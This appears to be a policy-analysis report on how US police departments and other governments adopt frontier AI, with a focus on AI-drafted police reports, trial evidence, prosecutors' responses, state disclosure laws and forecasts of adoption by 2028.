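The most capable general-purpose models have no obvious comparison group for estimating a base rate. Governments have had access to them for only a few years, so forecasters have to compare them with older technologies and judge how well the comparison fits.

A government uses frontier AI when officials, or software acting for them, give a frontier model a task whose results affect the public. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) lists tasks that British police could give to language models, including answering officers' questions about the rules, summarising reports, translating interviews and searching video for a "person on a bicycle". People object to such uses on familiar grounds, such as error, bias and privacy. But one model can do all these tasks, whereas a plate reader mainly records vehicles.

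### Six features compared

| Feature | Plate readers and facial recognition | Automated welfare decisions | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of trying | A camera contract, or a free trial | A large software project | Often nothing |
| Visibility | Cameras on poles and vans | A letter to the claimant | Text that looks like an official's own |
| New hardware | Usually needed | Little | Little |
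| Suppliers | A few | A few large contractors | A few model developers, many resellers |
| Speed of change | Years | Years | Months |
| Who decides first | Council, sheriff or police chief | Agency or legislature | Often an individual employee |

No single earlier case matches the last column. Welfare software comes closest on visibility, and Clearview's free trials of face search come closest on cost and control. Plate readers are the worst match, though they supply most of the data on how police technology spreads.

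The supplier market has two layers, product vendors and model developers. Axon, the body camera maker, sells a report-writing tool called Draft One that ran on an OpenAI model when Westword described it. Departments that buy competing products may be relying on the same model, and would then share its errors. Researchers who recorded only the brand names would miss this overlap.

The United States has more than 18,000 police agencies, and about three-quarters have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. A department that small rarely has anyone who can evaluate a language model. If Shipan and Volden's finding about small cities also applies to small police departments, they will rely heavily on imitation.

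### New capabilities in old equipment

The diffusion models in the earlier sections all assume that places adopt one at a time, but a software update can reach many places at once. Suppose a company has plate cameras in 5,000 towns and adds a search that finds any vehicle or person matching a description typed in ordinary words. All 5,000 towns could have the search on the same morning. No town would have copied another, and the councils would have voted only on cameras that read plates.

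Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, describes this route as an advantage in the company's *2025 Annual Report* (2026): "We do not need to convince anyone to carry a new device." Within months of its launch, more than 500 agencies had started using Axon Assistant, which translates conversations and answers questions about policy through the body camera. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* reports that 17,000 law enforcement agencies have Axon contracts, so those 500 were about 3% of the total. Only about 30% of Axon's customers have premium subscriptions, so many customers' plans probably didn't include the assistant.

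A forecaster therefore needs to know how many places have the equipment and what share of them will turn on the new feature, because far more places can have a feature than use it. Kennewick, Washington, got AI features when it renewed its body camera contract, which would have cost about the same without them. A contract database would list Kennewick as an adopter, but its police had not turned the features on when Proof News spoke to them, because they had not decided whether AI should draft reports of arrests or only of minor incidents.

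Default settings also matter, because a feature that arrives switched on stays in use unless someone objects, and people who would object may not know it exists. If it arrives switched off, someone has to argue for turning it on. Local laws that require a council to approve surveillance technology could cover updates too, but only if they treat a new capability as a new acquisition.

Updates can also spread refusal. When Flock excluded federal agencies from its nationwide sharing setting, the rule changed for every customer at once.

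### Staff who start before their government decides

The National Policing Institute (2026) held a roundtable on AI in April 2026. Of the agencies represented, 83% had formally deployed at least one AI tool. No participant reported being without AI, so the other 17% seem to have had it without formally adopting it. In 44% of the agencies, nobody had received AI-specific training. Agencies that send someone to an AI roundtable are not typical, so the percentages are probably too high for American police in general.

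Some officers already use public chatbots on their own, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Surveys cited in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that 40% of American employees overall used AI at work in 2025, twice the share two years earlier.

When staff use chatbots before their city has approved any, the city may sign a contract for an approved one to get them off the others. It would have had the same reason to sign if no neighbour had a contract. An event history model would date the adoption to the contract, perhaps two years after use began. A ban is also harder to enforce than it was for facial recognition, since an officer needs only a phone to use a chatbot.

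### Police reports drafted by language models

AI-drafted police reports are the best-documented case so far. Software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative, following instructions that the supplier writes and normally keeps secret. The officer checks the draft, fills in gaps and pastes the result into the department's records system. A model that works only from the audio has no record of things the officer saw but nobody mentioned.

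Axon announced Draft One in spring 2024, and police in Frederick, Colorado, were among the first to adopt it, that May. Oklahoma City was another early user (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024, *Cops are using AI to write reports*). Truleo and Policereports.ai sold rival products, but Axon had a large advantage because it was already the biggest supplier of body cameras. EFF attributes the tool's rapid spread partly to bundling. Departments get Draft One through an add-on at the top tier of a plan that also covers Tasers, cameras and storage (Covering Companies, 2025, *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push*).

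**Time saved.** Axon has advertised a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%. KQED's reporting includes figures from the same department of eight minutes a report instead of 23, a cut of 65%. Axon also told Proof News that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each. That is nearly as long as a Fort Collins officer took to write a whole report without it. Reports may take longer elsewhere, but the figures are hard to reconcile.

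Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No man's hand*, ran a randomised trial of software that drafts police reports, with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Ian Adams had expected the software to save time, but it made no difference. Matthew Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant, thinks that officers spent the time they saved on checking drafts and still had to enter data that the software couldn't handle. Adams said on the Just Science podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that about half of the officers who used the software nevertheless believed it had saved them time. A chief who asked those officers, or heard their view from a neighbouring chief, would have been wrongly told that the software saved time.

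Police in Anchorage, Alaska, got the same result in a three-month trial and didn't keep the tool, EFF reported. Manchester also dropped it, according to Techdirt. Both departments acted on their own measurements, which almost no city in the predictive policing record clearly did. Their findings had less effect elsewhere. In October 2026, departments in Michigan were considering Draft One while Axon was still offering on its website to halve their writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

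**Accuracy.** Adams et al. later asked 92 supervisors, with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports, to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. Their guesses about which ones were AI-assisted were no better than chance. They rated the AI-assisted reports similar in overall quality but lower on accuracy. Adams told the ACLU that the difference would move a report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The evidence for this difference is moderate. The study tested six qualities, and with six independent tests there is about a one in four chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

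*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes an earlier blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, run by the developers of one drafting system. The assisted reports scored significantly higher on two of six measures, including terminology, and about the same on the rest. The two studies are compatible if the software makes the prose more professional without making the facts more accurate.

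Models have improved a great deal since the Manchester trial in 2024, so their output should need fewer corrections. There seems to be no independent trial of the tools police are buying now. The Manchester results are still a reason to be cautious about officers' impressions, but they are weak evidence of how much time a 2026 product saves.

In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI. Its memo, which GeekWire obtained, described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) calls the office the first to publicly refuse such reports.

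Most American prosecutors can't tell police what to buy, but they can make a purchase nearly worthless for every department in the county at once, which is an unusual form of coercion. Departments that share a prosecutor are therefore neighbours in a way that departments across the county line are not, because one department's careless report can cause all the others to lose the tool.

Outright refusal hasn't become the usual response. In September 2026, the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, urged caution (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). In November, prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

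State law has moved towards disclosure as well. Utah was the first state to require it and California the second, according to Policing Insight, although Police1 lists California as first. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice on every page and makes departments keep the AI's original draft and the recordings it was based on. Before the law took effect, EFF found from public records that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the software had written. Police in Fort Collins and in Lafayette, Indiana, had turned off the tool's default disclosures, according to *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice* in Kiowa County Press.

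Nobody has published a reliable count of the police departments that use AI to write reports, and Axon declined to give one in 2024. MPR News' *Here's how one Twin Cities police department is using AI* (2025) found three departments using Draft One around Minneapolis, and Jones described "a small but growing number" in Michigan. In a company survey summarised by Security Today (2026), 51% of first responders said they used AI to automate administrative tasks, which include much more than reports. Axon's broader AI plan brought in about $750 million of orders in 2025, or 10% of the company's total.

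Decisions differ from place to place. The council in Rialto, California, voted unanimously for a nine-year, $14.3 million package that included report drafting. In Pima County, Arizona, deputies began testing Draft One at the start of 2025, according to Fox News' *Arizona sheriff's office utilizing new AI program*. The deputies' union later helped defeat a $45 million AI contract there, partly because it wanted the money for officers. Understaffing was used to argue both for and against the software.

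### A conditional forecast

The forecast is whether a local police department with at least 100 officers will be officially and routinely using a language model to draft some of its incident reports as of 31 December 2028. A survey could answer this, and earlier surveys of departments this size provide the base rates.

Body cameras spread quickly, and four years after the killing in Ferguson, 64% of these departments had them. Plate readers took longer, going from roughly 22% to two-thirds of large agencies in ten years. The odds that a large agency used them therefore rose by a factor of about seven over the decade, equivalent to about one and a half every two years. If 15% of large departments now draft reports with AI, which is a guess, the plate reader pace would bring that share to about 21% by the end of 2028.

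The equipment is already in place and suppliers bundle the software with it, which favours the fast comparison, but the weak evidence of benefits and the prosecutors' doubts favour the slow one. A reasonable central forecast is 40%, with about an 80% chance that the true figure is between 20% and 65%. Departments with fewer than 25 officers will probably be well below that.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Revised central forecast |
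|---|---|
| Axon adds report drafting to its cheapest plan | 55% |
| An independent trial of a current tool finds large time savings | 45% |
| Courts throw out many cases because of errors in AI drafts | 30% |
| Prosecutors in several of the largest counties refuse AI drafts | 25% |

These revisions are judgements that draw on the earlier cases. A good trial changes the forecast only slightly because published trials have seldom changed what police buy. Prosecutors affect it more because police departments depend on them to take cases to court.

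State disclosure laws need a separate forecast. Two states had such laws at the end of 2025. At the average adoption rate that DellaVigna and Kim found for state laws in the 2010s, 5% a year, seven more would follow by the end of 2028, for a total of nine. The range is wide, perhaps four to 20, because that rate may be too high for a new kind of law, but some AI laws have spread much faster. Utah and California, the first two, don't help predict which states will be next, because one is firmly Republican and the other firmly Democratic.

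The two forecasts could both come true, because a department in a state with clear rules may find it easier to buy the software.

### An earlier analogy: self-driving cars

In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) tried to generalise from autonomous vehicles to other kinds of AI. They sorted state laws on autonomous vehicles from 2010 to 2023 into six topics, including insurance, licensing, testing and data privacy. Eighteen states had authorised tests on public roads, but only five had rules on the privacy of vehicle data. They saw cautious laws in the Northeast and more permissive ones in southern states such as Texas and Florida. They argued that the states would largely determine American AI policy because Congress was gridlocked.

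That main claim has held up well. Congress had not overridden state AI laws by early December 2026. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, in 2025. Fourteen states enacted these or similar laws in the first half of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The Illinois legislature approved a frontier AI bill that shares features with the California and New York laws but adds yearly outside audits (Duball and White, *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, 2026). So states are borrowing from each other as well as diverging.

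The regional pattern fits AI laws less well. Of the 14 states with new chatbot laws, Republicans controlled eight and Democrats six. Early leaders can also reverse themselves, as Colorado did when it repealed and replaced its AI Act in May 2026, according to LexBlog (2026). The vehicle study described regional patterns and was not designed to estimate whether one state's law affected another's.

Self-driving cars are also a poor guide to what governments do with AI themselves. A car company usually wants a state's legal permission before it puts driverless vehicles on the road, and states compete for its investment, so the laws came before most of the cars. Mallinson and colleagues cited a prediction of 3.5 million self-driving vehicles on American roads by 2025, but far fewer could drive without a human. Letting police write reports with a chatbot brings a state no such investment, and departments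 started doing it before legislatures acted.

### Where people use frontier models

Most data on the use of frontier models comes from the companies that sell them. Appel and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, sampled a million conversations with its Claude models from August 2025. They divided each place's share of the conversations by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means that a place used Claude in proportion to its working-age population.

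Israel scored 7.0, Singapore 4.6 and the United States 3.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Countries with 1% more income per working-age person had 0.7% more use on average. Among American states, 1% more income went with 1.8% more use, but income explained less than half of the differences between states. Appel and colleagues think people's occupations matter more. Washington, DC, scored highest in the United States at 3.82, and its residents asked unusually often for help with editing documents.

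Borders predicted scores poorly in some places. Utah scored 3.78, at least nine times as high as neighbouring Wyoming. Virginia, next to Washington, DC, scored 1.57. People don't need to see a neighbour using a chatbot before they try it, because everyone with an internet connection hears about it at about the same time and can try it the same day. How much of their work the model can do varies from person to person. A border effect would be easier to find for a technology that people see in the street.

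The data is of limited use for forecasting adoption by governments, because it covers one company's consumer product and counts people rather than agencies. It does suggest variables for a model of official use. The number of employees who mostly write or process text, the budget per employee and the number of vacancies might all predict adoption better than what the next county has done. Staff shortages are a plausible shared cause of adoption in neighbouring jurisdictions. In a survey quoted in Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026), about 75% of officers said understaffing had delayed their backup in emergencies.

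Every police department writes reports, so report writing is an exception to the rule about occupations. Differences between departments would depend more on which cameras they own and who prosecutes their cases.

### National governments

A national government that wants a frontier model for defence or intelligence has few suppliers to choose from, and its neighbours are, in effect, the other governments that use the same ones. If a developer forbids a use in its terms or withdraws a model, all its government customers are affected together, even if they are on different continents. Allies that exchange intelligence also have reason to choose compatible systems. Mallinson and colleagues noted that intelligence organisations around the world had provided Ukraine with AI software for analysing the war, so proximity to the battlefield hardly determined who helped.

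Rivals influence each other too. In the example of the two towns, the first town's cameras pushed thieves next door, which made cameras more valuable to the second town. Similarly, a military that expects its adversary to analyse intelligence faster may adopt a system it would otherwise have judged too unreliable.

Export rules divide countries into groups that face the same restrictions. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and a government that can't buy the best hardware has to find substitutes. Governments in the same group may come to resemble each other because they have the same few options. This is another case of Galton's problem, in which the common source is a foreign government's export policy.

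Downloadable models weaken all these ties. Once a government has a copy of a model on its own computers, the developer can't take it back or see what the government uses it for. Export rules are also hard to apply to a file that is already public. When a ministry downloads a model, there may be no contract, sales visit or tender for researchers to study. The ministry also gets no automatic updates, so it decides separately whether to adopt each new version.

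Secrecy makes the spread of military and intelligence AI difficult to observe. Countries announce AI strategies and partnerships, but public registers often leave these systems out. A count of announcements would therefore reflect which governments seek publicity rather than which ones have the systems. A numerical base rate would be falsely precise here, and the most a forecaster can do is watch suppliers' terms, export rules and the release of strong downloadable models.

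### How far to trust the analogy

The best argument for using the older cases is that the same police chiefs, councils and prosecutors are deciding, often under contracts with the same companies. Axon's offer of free body cameras in 2017 helped put in place the equipment through which it now sells AI. Departments again bought a product before independent testing and kept buying it after the first tests were disappointing. A forecaster who ignores this history has to rely on intuition or on suppliers' projections, and suppliers' claims about time saved have held up poorly so far.

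Those who doubt the analogy can point out that plate readers did much the same job in 2019 as in 2012, so a trial stayed relevant for years, whereas a language model may be two generations old by the time a journal publishes a study of it. Adoption is also harder to count, because a contract for drafting reports can grow to cover translation, legal questions and video search without another vote. A department that counts as one adopter in 2026 may be using several contested capabilities in 2028.

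Each argument is partly right. The history is a fair guide to how governments buy and how little they learn from one another beforehand, but a poor guide to how well the product will work, and so to how long today's objections will last. King County's memo cited a factual error, and that objection should weaken as models make fewer mistakes. Other objections don't depend on the model's quality. Adams and Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, argued in the Just Science podcast that officers remember events better when they write the account themselves, which matters when a case reaches trial a year later. More accurate drafts could make their memory worse, since officers would have less reason to read the drafts closely.
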